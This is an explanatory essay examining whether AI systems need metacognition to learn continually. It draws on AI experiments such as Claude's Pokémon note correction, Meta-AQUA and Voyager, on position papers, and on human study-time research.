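# Metacognition as a precondition for efficient continual learning in AI systems

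## What are metacognition and continual learning, and what exactly is claimed?

Metacognition is a system's assessment of its own knowledge or thinking, and its use of that assessment to guide what it does. Psychologists introduced the word in the 1970s to describe people. Continual learning, a term from machine learning, means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping earlier abilities. People do this without much trouble, but AI systems still do it poorly. Several researchers argue that an AI system that goes on learning after its release must be able to judge its own knowledge, because otherwise it cannot choose well what to learn or when to ask for feedback, or mark which of its updates are doubtful.

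In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which its Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red and kept notes in a folder. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A healing station stands near the entrance, but Claude wrote down that it was on the eastern side, so after leaving the station it acted as though it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then ran a review step in which the model compared the same notes with the verbatim log of the session. The model found and corrected the mistake, then reached the city in a little under two thousand steps.

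The wrong note caused harm partly because it wasn't marked as doubtful. A player who had written "east side, I think" would probably have gone back to check after the first fall. Similarly, a household robot that meets an unfamiliar dishwasher can act on what it already knows, ask the owner, or practise first. The sensible choice depends on how good its present knowledge is.

### Monitoring and control

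The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out the standard model of metacognition in the early 1990s. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, gives its three principles. Mental processes divide into an object level, which remembers, perceives or solves problems, and a meta level. The meta level holds a running model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control sends commands in the other direction. At Mt. Moon, steering the character and writing notes were object-level work. Noticing that a note conflicts with the log is monitoring, and rewriting the note is control.

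*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may carry information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it, so monitoring does not guarantee control. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, finds that AI research has so far built mostly monitors, with very little work on control. He also gives a reason not to judge a monitor in isolation. One system for turning word problems into equations flagged errors with a precision of only 0.488, meaning that more than half of its alarms were false, yet its overall accuracy was 0.877. Each alarm triggered a stronger model, so a false alarm presumably led to little more than an unnecessary second check. Conversely, in some classification problems a very accurate error detector does not improve the answers, because detecting an error does not supply the correction.

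None of this requires consciousness. Proust describes a dispute over whether metacognition needs explicit beliefs about one's own mind or whether feelings of uncertainty are enough. But 20-month-olds selectively turn to a caregiver when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they can talk about their own mental states. For the claim about AI, it is enough that a system can estimate its own chance of error and has a rule for acting on that estimate.

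The definition of metacognition needs a limit, or it becomes too broad to be useful. Proust reports the concern that if unconscious feedback counts, then keeping one's balance would seem to be metacognition too. The usual reply is that metacognition concerns the quality of information, such as whether a memory is right. Machine learning has a parallel problem, because ordinary training procedures compute an error and adjust the model to reduce it. If that counted as self-assessment, all such learning would be metacognitive, and the claim that continual learning needs metacognition would be trivially true. A workable distinction is that using an error to correct the answer is object-level learning, while using a record of past errors, or a forecast of future ones, to decide what to practise next is metacognition.

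Researchers who study language models often don't make this distinction. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition, and many papers that apply the word to any prompt asking a model to review and revise its answer. A result about "metacognition" may therefore concern confidence scores, written reflections, or changes in what a system does next, and only the last involves control.

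Metacognition is *intrinsic* when the learner directs its own learning, and *extrinsic* when a procedure that people designed and fixed directs it. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) argues for the intrinsic kind, but its definition of metacognitive learning covers both. Under that definition, knowledge of goals, strategies and the agent's abilities informs a plan for what to learn and how, and evaluation leads to revisions of the plan. Claude's correction falls between the two kinds, because the model found the error but researchers decided when it should look.

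### Where a deployed model can keep what it learns

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time. Because the same weights serve many abilities, an adjustment that improves one ability can damage another. Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as when "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks". Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is no less inevitable in large language models. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new.

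A deployed language model could store a lesson in its weights, in external memory, or in its context. External memory is a database or a folder of notes, like Claude's, that the model searches and reads as needed. The context is the text the model can see during a session, which in some systems can reach one or two million tokens (fragments of words).

A lesson in a model's context is easy to add but doesn't last. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad for several paragraphs and improved once he showed it his own rewrites, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. External memory lasts beyond the session, but only as text, and Patel doubts that text can convey every skill. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt, and the next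 has to play from written notes on what went wrong.

Lessons stored in a model's weights last and can change how the model generalizes, but they are also the hardest to remove. Correcting a note takes one edit, whereas removing one false fact from the weights without harming the rest is still an open research problem, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* observes. Some content is also better stored outside the weights. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trains a model on news of invented events. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on questions about those events to 79.07%, against 53.73% for an alternative method. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of a hurricane, and an ordinary database lookup did better on those.

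Most deployed models nevertheless have fixed weights. Forgetting is the main technical reason, and the safe way to avoid it, retraining on all the old and new data, is slow and expensive. Another reason, according to Transformer, is that if a model updated itself on every user's feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users could erode its original training.

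Some developers are loosening this arrangement. The coding-tool company Cursor evaluates new versions of its Composer model every five hours and deploys a version only if it beats the old one on an internal benchmark. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described this loop in a September 2026 discussion, along with the problems that arise when developers take the idea further. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for a single firm or task, models trained on worked examples begin to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains on a reward for good outcomes, changes the weights much less, so the model forgets less but also gains little new knowledge.

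### How large an obstacle is this?

Patel called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" in June 2025. He argued that people are useful mostly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Anthropic's leadership disagreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

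Others argue that the problem may not need solving. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the economy without it. Patel gives the best version of this view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he suggests that if a new employee needs six months to become productive, six months of experience might one day fit in the context. He does not accept this view, because he says a store of raw experience that only grows will not scale, and people seem to compress what they learn in a way that helps them generalize.

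By late November 2026, published work had not borne out Douglas's forecast, though it had moved closer to it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) starts from the premise that existing models cannot transfer what they learn in context to long-term storage. Its method adds a scheduled offline phase in which the model moves recent lessons into its weights and then rehearses on data it generates. When the model learned to translate new languages one after another, it kept the earlier ones almost intact. Search Engine Journal lists the limits: the experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Google did not report how much compute the method uses, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

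In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights without a training run and gains 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that every session began from the original weights. Because the gains did not accumulate across sessions, the result falls short of continual learning.

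Experts do not agree either. In the September discussion (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*), Beren Millidge, the technical head of the AI company Zyphra, said that if AI progress were to stall by 2036, his default explanation would include unsolved continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

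This dispute matters less to the claim about metacognition than one might expect, because a system that learns only through notes or a very long context still has to choose what to keep and how much to trust it. The failure at Mt. Moon, for example, involved no change of weights.

### Two distinctions about uncertainty

To say that a learner "knows what it does not know" runs together several abilities, and different parts of the claim need different ones.

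Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and more data does not remove it. Suppose a learner has watched ten thousand flips of coin A, half of them heads. Coin B it has never seen flipped, but it knows that B has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Its forecast for the next flip is 50% in both cases. One flip of B settles everything about B, while another flip of A teaches it next to nothing. Information theory separates the two parts:

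$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{average uncertainty if the truth were known} + \text{information the next observation would give}$$

Each coin has one bit of total uncertainty. For A, almost all of it is aleatoric (the first term on the right), and for B, all of it is epistemic (the second term). A learner that practises wherever its confidence is lowest cannot tell the coins apart, and may use all its flips on A.

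The other distinction is between two measures of how good confidence estimates are, calibration and discrimination. A learner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones (Liu and colleagues call it metacognitive sensitivity). A learner can have either without the other. Suppose three learners each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, and asking for help always fixes a wrong answer.

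| Learner | Confidence it gives | Errors left after help on its 30 least confident answers | Errors left if it asks whenever confidence is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 21 on average (it has to pick at random) | 0, after 100 requests |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 12 on average | 6, after 40 requests |
| C | 99% on its right answers, 95% on its wrong ones | 0 | 30, after no requests |

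Learner A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while Learner C has perfect discrimination but is very poorly calibrated. When the budget for help is fixed, the benefit of that help depends on discrimination, so C does best of the three. When the learner must decide for itself whether to ask, its level of confidence also matters, and C does worst because it never asks.

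### The claim, in three parts and three strengths

The claim is that self-assessment helps a continual learner in three ways. First, it helps the learner choose what to learn. In the Pokémon experiments, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted down nearly everything, close to a million characters in 413 files after about ten thousand steps, and won one badge. The newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four, but it is also better in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of note-taking. Second, self-assessment helps the learner decide when to seek feedback, as when the robot asks about the dishwasher before it breaks something. Third, it lets the learner mark uncertain updates, so that it can still revise a shaky lesson, like the one about the healing station, instead of treating it as fact.

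How much the claim says depends on how strongly one takes it. *Efficient learning* means reaching a given level of performance with fewer labels, demonstrations, trials or computations. On that measure current models have a long way to go: Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens' worth of words by adulthood, against tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. Write $n_S(p)$ for the amount of such resources that a learner with strategy $S$ needs to reach performance $p$ on new tasks while keeping its old abilities. Let $M$ be a good strategy that uses self-assessment. Three claims of rising strength are then:

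1. Self-knowledge helps: $n_M(p)$ is smaller than $n_R(p)$, where $R$ is the same learner with its material chosen at random, over a useful range of tasks.
2. Efficiency requires it: for *every* strategy $S$ that ignores the learner's own state, $n_S(p)$ is much larger than $n_M(p)$.
3. Continual learning requires it: for every such $S$, $n_S(p)$ is infinite. The learner never gets there, or gets there only by losing what it had.

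An ordinary experiment can test the claim that self-knowledge helps. Researchers give two copies of a learner the same budget, which includes any resources used to estimate uncertainty. One copy chooses its examples by its own uncertainty, and the other gets a random sample. As a control, researchers can shuffle the confidence scores among the examples. If the first copy keeps its advantage after the shuffling, self-knowledge was not the source. Repeated failure to beat random choice would count against the claim, as would gains confined to a few convenient tasks.

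To say that efficiency *requires* self-knowledge is to say that no learner without it can be efficient, and successful experiments with self-assessing learners can't establish that, however many there are. Better support would be a mathematical lower bound on the resources a learner needs if it ignores its own state, or experiments in which efficiency falls steadily as researchers degrade the self-assessment and nothing else makes up the loss. A fixed curriculum or a plain random sample that did equally well with the same resources would count against the claim. Whether a system is a counterexample can also depend on whether extrinsic metacognition counts. Cursor's five-hourly test assesses the model's state, but engineers built the test and the rule that acts on it. If that counts as metacognition, few efficient learners will lack it, so counterexamples will be harder to find than if only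 the intrinsic kind counts.

The claim that all continual learning requires self-assessment is the strongest of the three and the easiest to test. Refuting it would take only one system that keeps acquiring new abilities, retains its old ones, and never uses an estimate of its own state. The obvious candidate is a network that replays a random sample of its old data on a fixed schedule.

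## Who argues that a continual learner needs metacognition, and how does the argument run?

Decades before large language models existed, researchers argued that learning machines need knowledge of themselves. They presented working systems along with their arguments, so readers can check what each system showed. Recent versions of the argument claim more but rest mostly on reasoning and on other people's experiments.

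### Early systems

Meta-AQUA, a program from the 1990s, read short stories and tried to explain why the characters acted as they did. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, give the example of a story in which a woman called Lynn hits a baseball. If the program's memory holds only one reason for hitting things, to hurt them, it will predict that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. The prediction fails when the program reads that she hit the ball hard so that it would reach her friend in left field.

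At the time, a system's designer usually decided what it should learn from such a failure and which learning algorithm it should run. Meta-AQUA made these decisions itself. It examined a record of its own reasoning to find the cause of the failure, set itself a learning goal, such as acquiring the missing explanation for hitting, and then planned which of its learning algorithms to run and in what order. The diagnosis matters because the same failure can have different causes. A program that can't explain an event may lack the relevant fact, in which case it needs new information, or it may have failed to retrieve a fact it already has, in which case it needs to reorganize its memory.

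The order of the algorithms matters because they can interfere with each other. Suppose one algorithm deletes every memory at or below some confidence threshold, and another raises the confidence of particular memories. If the deletion runs first, it removes memories that the other algorithm would have saved. Cox and Ram compared Meta-AQUA with a version that had no learning goals, and the full system did significantly better. They also found that running the algorithms in an arbitrary order could make the program perform worse than if it had learned nothing. They concluded that "introspection is necessary for effective learning".

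The claim that metacognition is necessary rests on a comparison between two versions of one program. That experiment supports a narrower claim, that a program needs some way to order its learning algorithms if they interfere with each other. In the deletion example, a designer could have fixed a good order in advance, and a learner with only one algorithm wouldn't have the problem. But the finding that badly organized learning can be worse than none is relevant to continual learning, where new lessons can damage old ones.

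Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, started from a different problem, brittleness, in which a system that works as designed fails completely when something small changes. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. Another is a satellite that was told to turn away from Earth but not to turn back, and once it had turned, nobody could send it another command.

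Their remedy is the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes an anomaly (any deviation from what it expected), assesses it, and guides a response into place. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* lists possible responses, including ignoring the anomaly, getting help, and trial and error. The loop requires less self-knowledge than Meta-AQUA's diagnosis does. The vehicle didn't need to know about the fence, as long as it expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving.

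Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on a reinforcement learner in a grid of 64 squares, with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, they abruptly changed the rewards' values. Ordinary learners did worse the larger the change was. A simple version of the loop, which relearned everything once its expectations had failed three times, beat the ordinary learners after large changes. A more elaborate version, which chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and relearning everything, did best overall but lagged somewhat after medium-sized changes.

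This experiment comes closest of the early ones to testing the claim about continual learning, and it favours the weakest form of the claim. Self-monitoring helped, mainly when the world had changed a lot. But an ordinary reinforcement learner also keeps adjusting after a change, though it did so less effectively in these tests.

The loop also helped a dialogue system decide when to ask about a word. When a user told an earlier system to "send the Metro to Boston", it replied only that it could not process the request. The version with the loop detected that it had no entry for "Metro", asked what the word meant, and then carried out the command. Anderson and Perlis hoped that such learners would eventually decide "what, when, and how to learn". However, the module that ran the loop did not learn. Anderson and Perlis found the idea of training it intriguing, but they left that for later work.

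Neither programme produced a finished theory. Cox, Oates and Perlis write in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* that the existing theories and implementations have many problems and lack detail, citing Meta-AQUA and the metacognitive loop as their two examples.

In the early 2020s, Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago and his colleagues proposed *self-initiated open-world learning*, which brings the idea closer to current machine learning. A standard image classifier assigns every image to a category from its training data, even if the image belongs to none of them. Liu's example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. No engineer is there to label new faces, so the robot has to gather the labels itself. To do that, it must first detect that it doesn't know a guest's face. It can then ask for the guest's name, take some photographs, and train on them.

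Even here, the self-assessment isn't strictly necessary for learning. A robot that asked every guest's name at every meeting would also learn the new faces, but it would learn inefficiently because it would annoy guests with many needless questions.

### Liu and van der Schaar's case for intrinsic metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) give the most detailed current statement of the argument in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. They discuss language-model agents, which use memory and tools to act with some independence. They argue that such an agent can't keep improving across many kinds of task unless it manages at least part of its own learning.

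They illustrate the three parts of this management (knowledge, planning and evaluation) with an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows that she has endurance but not much agility, that the sport involves handling a ball, and that mastering the basics first worked in her old sport. She uses this knowledge to plan her training, starting with basic drills and moving to complex ones. As she trains, she tracks how many of her passes succeed and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

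An agent could follow the same steps. It might plan to store facts in external memory and improve its reasoning through fine-tuning, which is further training of its weights. It would then compare how much it gained from each. Liu and van der Schaar distinguish this from reflection on a single task. An agent reflects on a task when it rereads a failed answer and repairs it, and on its learning when it assesses whether its last month of practice was worthwhile.

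Liu and van der Schaar call a part of the learning process intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions in that part while it is learning. If the agent chooses its next task, for example, that part is intrinsic, even though people wrote the code that lets it choose and instructed it to reflect.

By this standard, most self-improving agents are extrinsic, because people fix the pool of tasks, the rule for picking among them, the training method and the measure of success. Liu and van der Schaar predict that such fixed procedures will fail in two situations.

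A change of domain is one way a fixed training procedure can fail. Training a model on its own correct answers suits mathematics, where a program can compare each answer with a key, but not fine motor skills, which have no answer key. Whenever the tasks no longer fit the procedure's assumptions, people have to design a new procedure.

The other is a mismatch between the learning procedure and the learner, which develops as the learner improves. Simple corrections help a beginning athlete, but an advanced one needs subtler adjustments that a procedure designed for beginners won't supply. As evidence, they cite the generation-verification gap, in which self-improvement stalls because a model becomes better at producing answers than at checking them. But a model with that weakness also seems a poor candidate to manage its own learning.

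### What the case studies support

To back up the argument, Liu and van der Schaar examine three earlier systems, which they arrange from the least intrinsic to the most.

STaR, a 2022 method for teaching a language model to reason, starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems with answers but no reasoning. The model attempts the problems, and STaR fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the right answer. STaR can also give the model the answer as a hint, so that the model writes reasoning that leads to it. Liu and van der Schaar classify almost all of this as extrinsic, because the model doesn't assess its own abilities, track its progress or change how it learns.

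Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the building game Minecraft, writes each new skill as a short program and saves it in a library. It tracks what it can do, judges which tasks it could learn next, and chooses among them, balancing exploration against the chance of success. It learned more than agents that followed an expert-designed curriculum. But its method of acquiring skills never changes, which Liu and van der Schaar suspect would hold it back in more complex settings.

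The 2023 project Generative Agents put simulated characters in a small virtual world. From time to time, a character reviews its memories and draws a broader conclusion, for example that it has become interested in academic research. It stores this conclusion, which then affects its later plans. Liu and van der Schaar count this as metacognitive reflection because it changes long-term behaviour and isn't tied to a particular task.

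They read the series as preliminary evidence that agents with more intrinsic metacognition improve for longer and acquire more varied and more novel abilities. That seems to me a lot to conclude from three systems that differ in nearly everything else.

STaR changes a model's weights, while Voyager and Generative Agents store their lessons outside the weights, where catastrophic forgetting is much less of a threat. If Voyager keeps improving for longer, its storage could explain that just as well as its self-knowledge could. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that Generative Agents isn't mainly about acquiring problem-solving abilities, so it can't show that such abilities grow faster. The most useful evidence is Voyager's comparison of the agent's own choice of tasks with the experts' curriculum, which shows that an agent can beat one fixed plan in one game.

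Liu and van der Schaar write that substantiating their hypothesis "will require rigorous, systematic studies" of intrinsic against extrinsic metacognition. They also propose ways to measure an agent's metacognition. One infers good metacognition from fast improvement, so a researcher who used it could not then show that metacognition causes fast improvement. Another avoids this circularity by testing the components of metacognition separately, for instance by checking whether the agent estimates the difficulty of a task correctly. It is harder to carry out, because the researcher often has to work out whether the agent could have made a better decision.

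The title of their paper is also stronger than their recommendation. They think an agent with complete control of its learning risks getting stuck in unproductive loops or drifting away from what people want, while complete human control makes people the bottleneck. They therefore favour sharing the work. People might set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over control gradually as the agent proves reliable. Until monitoring is much better, they would confine learning by trial and error to closed test environments. They argue that lasting, general self-improvement needs *some* intrinsic metacognition, but they leave open how much.

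### Weaker and stronger versions

The cognitive scientists Steyvers and Peters (2025) make a more cautious case in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. They suggest that better metacognition may help language models learn more efficiently. They reason from people, who direct effort towards what they sense they don't know. Uncertainty can also prompt a learner to seek information, which is a simple form of curiosity. And in reinforcement learning, a learner can compare its confidence with the outcome and learn from the difference. Steyvers and Peters say only that these benefits could carry over to AI, so their argument supports only the claim that self-knowledge helps.

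Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point. They write about wisdom, by which they mean skill with problems that resist exact analysis. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She has to recognize a gap in her own knowledge, find someone who can fill it, and judge whether the advice fits the case. Johnson and colleagues argue that comparable abilities would make AI more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

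Johnson and colleagues aren't mainly concerned with continual learning, but parts of their argument apply to it. They suggest that a wise system would look for deficiencies in its training data and perhaps request more data. They also speculate about a scheme in which a model periodically stops acting, replays earlier work, sets alternative lines of reasoning against each other, and updates its estimates of its own reliability before it resumes. This resembles the review step that let Claude correct its note about Mt. Moon, except that the model would also revise how much it trusts itself. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question where metacognition would not be worthwhile.

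Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) are much less cautious in *Bridging the Gap*. They name seven capacities that they say current AI lacks, including self-monitoring and awareness of the limits of its knowledge. Without reporting any experiments, they assert that systems that cannot model their own ignorance "cannot meaningfully advance toward autonomous, self-directed learning", and that scaling alone won't help.

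Part of this claim is nearly true by definition, because a learner that directs its own learning must have some basis for doing so. But a system can learn continually under someone else's direction, so the claim doesn't hold for continual learning in general. The factual part is also doubtful. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues say neural networks do not signal uncertainty about their own knowledge, but Steyvers and Peters cite studies in which the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers help separate right answers from wrong ones.

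### The argument step by step

These authors differ in emphasis, but most of their arguments share a core that runs roughly as follows:

1. Feedback is scarce. A learner can't get a label, a demonstration or a practice run for everything it meets.
2. The value of an example depends on what the learner lacks. A demonstration of something it can already do teaches it little.
3. Choosing examples well therefore takes an estimate of what the learner lacks.
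4. What the learner lacks changes as it learns and as its tasks change, so an estimate fixed from outside goes stale.
5. A learner that is to go on learning efficiently must therefore keep its own estimate up to date and act on it.

Feedback is scarcer in some tasks than in others. Each demonstration for a household robot takes a person's time, but a chess program can play as many practice games as its computing power allows, and the rules determine who won. Poor choices still waste computation, but they matter less when computation is plentiful. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition largely serves to conserve scarce mental resources, and that an AI with more computing power might face a very different problem. Evidence that people need self-knowledge to learn well may therefore not apply to machines.

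That the value of an example depends on the learner's gaps is hard to deny. How much it varies is again empirical, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a robot needs $N$ skills and lacks $k$ of them, and one demonstration teaches one skill. A robot that knows its gaps needs $k$ demonstrations. A robot that watches demonstrations of all $N$ skills in random order will, on average, have filled its last gap after

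$$\frac{k(N+1)}{k+1}$$

demonstrations. With 100 skills and 90 gaps, the comparison is 90 demonstrations against about 100, so self-knowledge saves very little. With 10 gaps it is 10 against about 92. Knowing what it lacks is thus worth most to a learner that already knows a great deal, which is the usual position of a system that goes on learning after its release. The example exaggerates the advantage in one respect, because real demonstrations often help with neighbouring skills too, and then a random sample does better.

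The argument that metacognition is necessary, and not just useful, rests on the premise that choosing well requires an estimate of what the learner lacks. But an engineer who knows that robots of this model usually struggle with dishwashers and ironing could put those demonstrations first without examining this particular robot. Her order could be nearly as good as one based on the robot's actual gaps. To establish that efficiency requires self-knowledge, these authors would have to show that every such order is much worse, and none of them does.

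Another gap in the argument is that stale estimates don't by themselves show a need for intrinsic metacognition, because a fixed procedure can keep estimates current. A list of weak skills that an engineer drew up in March will be out of date by June, but she could instead write a test that produces a new list every night. STaR works somewhat like this. Its rule for selecting training material never changes, but the material does, because the model solves different problems as it improves. The argument therefore also needs the claim that fixed procedures go stale. Liu and van der Schaar's two predicted failures are meant to support that claim, which is the part of their case that most needs experiments. The same worry applies to an agent's own self-assessment, and they concede that its initial metacognitive abilities may not remain good enough as it develops.

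A better reason to want the estimate inside the learner may be that it reduces testing. To find the robot's 10 gaps by testing all 100 skills, the engineer needs 100 trials, and if a trial takes as much effort as a demonstration, the tests take more effort than the list saves. If the robot's own confidence already separates the 10 skills it lacks from the 90 it has, the engineer can get the list with almost no effort. This only works if the robot's confidence discriminates well, which researchers can measure.

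None of the five steps involves forgetting. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is about how efficiently a learner improves, so the argument can't show that continual learning is impossible without self-knowledge. That would take an additional premise, such as that a learner can't protect its old abilities if it can't assess them. The steps also rely on feedback being correct when it arrives, so they give no reason to mark some lessons as doubtful. The case for marking them has to start from the fact that some of what a learner takes in is wrong.

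## Do people who judge their own knowledge better also learn better?

People who judge their own knowledge accurately often do well on tests. Ruth Maki and Sharon Berry found in 1984 that students who scored above the median on a test had predicted their results more accurately than students who scored below it. But the claim about AI requires accurate self-knowledge to *cause* better learning, and this correlation has other explanations. Able students may be good at both learning and judging what they know. Multiple-choice tests can also create some of the correlation. If a student correctly says that she hasn't learned an item but then guesses the right answer, her judgement is counted as wrong. Weak students guess more often, so this lowers the measured accuracy of their judgements more.

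Other early studies found no benefit from accurate monitoring. *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003) discusses a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues in which the group that monitored its learning less accurately remembered more. Begg's team concluded that "memory monitoring does not make a valuable contribution to memory". However, accurate monitoring can only help learners who are free to act on it, and the team had fixed the study time for every item, so participants could not use their judgements to change how long they studied each one.

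In *Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2011), adults studied texts on screen or on paper. When study time was fixed, both groups scored equally well on the test. When readers set their own time, those using a screen scored lower, predicted their scores less accurately and managed their time more erratically. So people can learn less in one setting because they manage their study worse there, even if they could learn the material equally well in both. But the experiment varied the medium rather than how accurately readers judged their own knowledge, so screen readers may have differed in some other way, such as how seriously they took the task.

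### Changing the judgement but not the memory

In *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn (2008) separated judgements of learning, which are people's forecasts of whether they will later recall an item, from actual recall. Participants learned word pairs over two rounds. Some pairs appeared once in the first round and three times in the second, and others three times and then once. By the end, participants could recall both kinds about equally well. But they gave lower forecasts for the pairs that had appeared only once at first, apparently because they remembered failing on them in the first test. They then chose those pairs more often for restudy.

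Recall was equal, so the judgement, not the state of the memories, can explain the choice. Rhodes and Castel (2009), in *Metacognitive illusions for auditory information*, produced a similar effect with sound. People predicted that they would remember loud words better than quiet ones, although volume didn't affect recall, and they preferred to restudy the quiet words.

These experiments establish that monitoring drives control in people, but not that it improves learning. If anything, they show the opposite, because participants based their study choices on a difference that didn't exist.

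### Does it help to let people choose?

Nate Kornell and Janet Metcalfe (2006) tested this more directly in *Study efficacy and the region of proximal learning framework*. Participants studied a list of word pairs and selected half of them for restudy. The experimenters then gave them either the half they had selected or the other half. Kornell and Bjork (2007) report that people mostly picked the pairs they had yet to learn. Participants who restudied the pairs they had selected did better on the later test.

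The design randomizes who gets their choice, so the difference is causal. But the comparison favors the learners' choices, because people whose choices the experimenters overrode had to restudy pairs they mostly knew already, which is about the worst use of the time. A random selection would be a fairer comparison. An observer who had seen the first test could also presumably have picked much the same pairs without knowing the learner's feelings about them.

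In 1972, Richard Atkinson used a computer to teach students German vocabulary. One group practised words in random order and another chose its own. For a third group, the computer kept a running estimate of how well each student knew each word, taking into account how hard the word was, and picked the words that promised the largest gain. On a test a week later, the random-order group recalled about 38% of the words, the self-directed group 58% and the computer-directed group 79%. The result favours extrinsic metacognition, in this case the computer's estimates, over the intrinsic kind, the students' own judgement of what to study.

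Giving people control over what they study can also make them learn less. Kornell and Bjork (2008) let participants drop flashcards from a stack of foreign vocabulary when they felt they knew them. This had a small but consistently negative effect on learning, even though it should have freed time for harder cards. People apparently dropped cards too early. Kornell and Bjork observe that errors in either monitoring or control can lead to poor study decisions. A learner who knows she can recall a word now may still be wrong to stop practising it, because she also has to predict how much she'll forget.

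This is compatible with the experiment in which Kornell and Metcalfe honoured people's choices, because the two decisions differ. Choosing which items fill a fixed number of restudy places requires only discrimination, while deciding when to stop also requires calibration, so a learner who is too confident overall will drop her cards too soon.

### Which gaps are worth filling

Learners who know which items they haven't learned must still choose which to study. In experiments by Metcalfe and Kornell (2003), performance was best when most of the study time went to items of medium difficulty. According to older theories, called discrepancy-reduction models, people compare their present knowledge with a goal and work on the largest gap, which would lead them to the hardest items. Metcalfe and Kornell also looked for evidence that this is the best policy and found none.

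The reason is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a student has time to practise one more word before a test. She has a 95% chance of recalling word A, 50% for B and 5% for C. Practice would raise these to 97%, 80% and 10%. The largest gap is C's, but practising it gains only 5 percentage points, against 30 for B. What matters is

$$\text{value of practice} = \text{expected performance after practice} - \text{present performance}$$

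and this is a fact about the learner's rate of improvement as well as her ignorance.

A person's *region of proximal learning* is Metcalfe's term for the items just beyond what they know. In *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?*, Metcalfe (2002) reports five experiments on how people divide their study time. As participants got more time, they shifted towards harder items. Experts also worked on harder items than novices did, as expected if the region moves with the learner's knowledge.

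*A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2005) describes a procedure for choosing what to study and for how long. A learner first sets aside the items she believes she knows, then works through the rest, starting with those closest to being learned. She stays with each item until she feels her progress slow. Her choice of item therefore depends on how well she thinks she knows it, while her persistence depends on how fast she thinks she is learning it.

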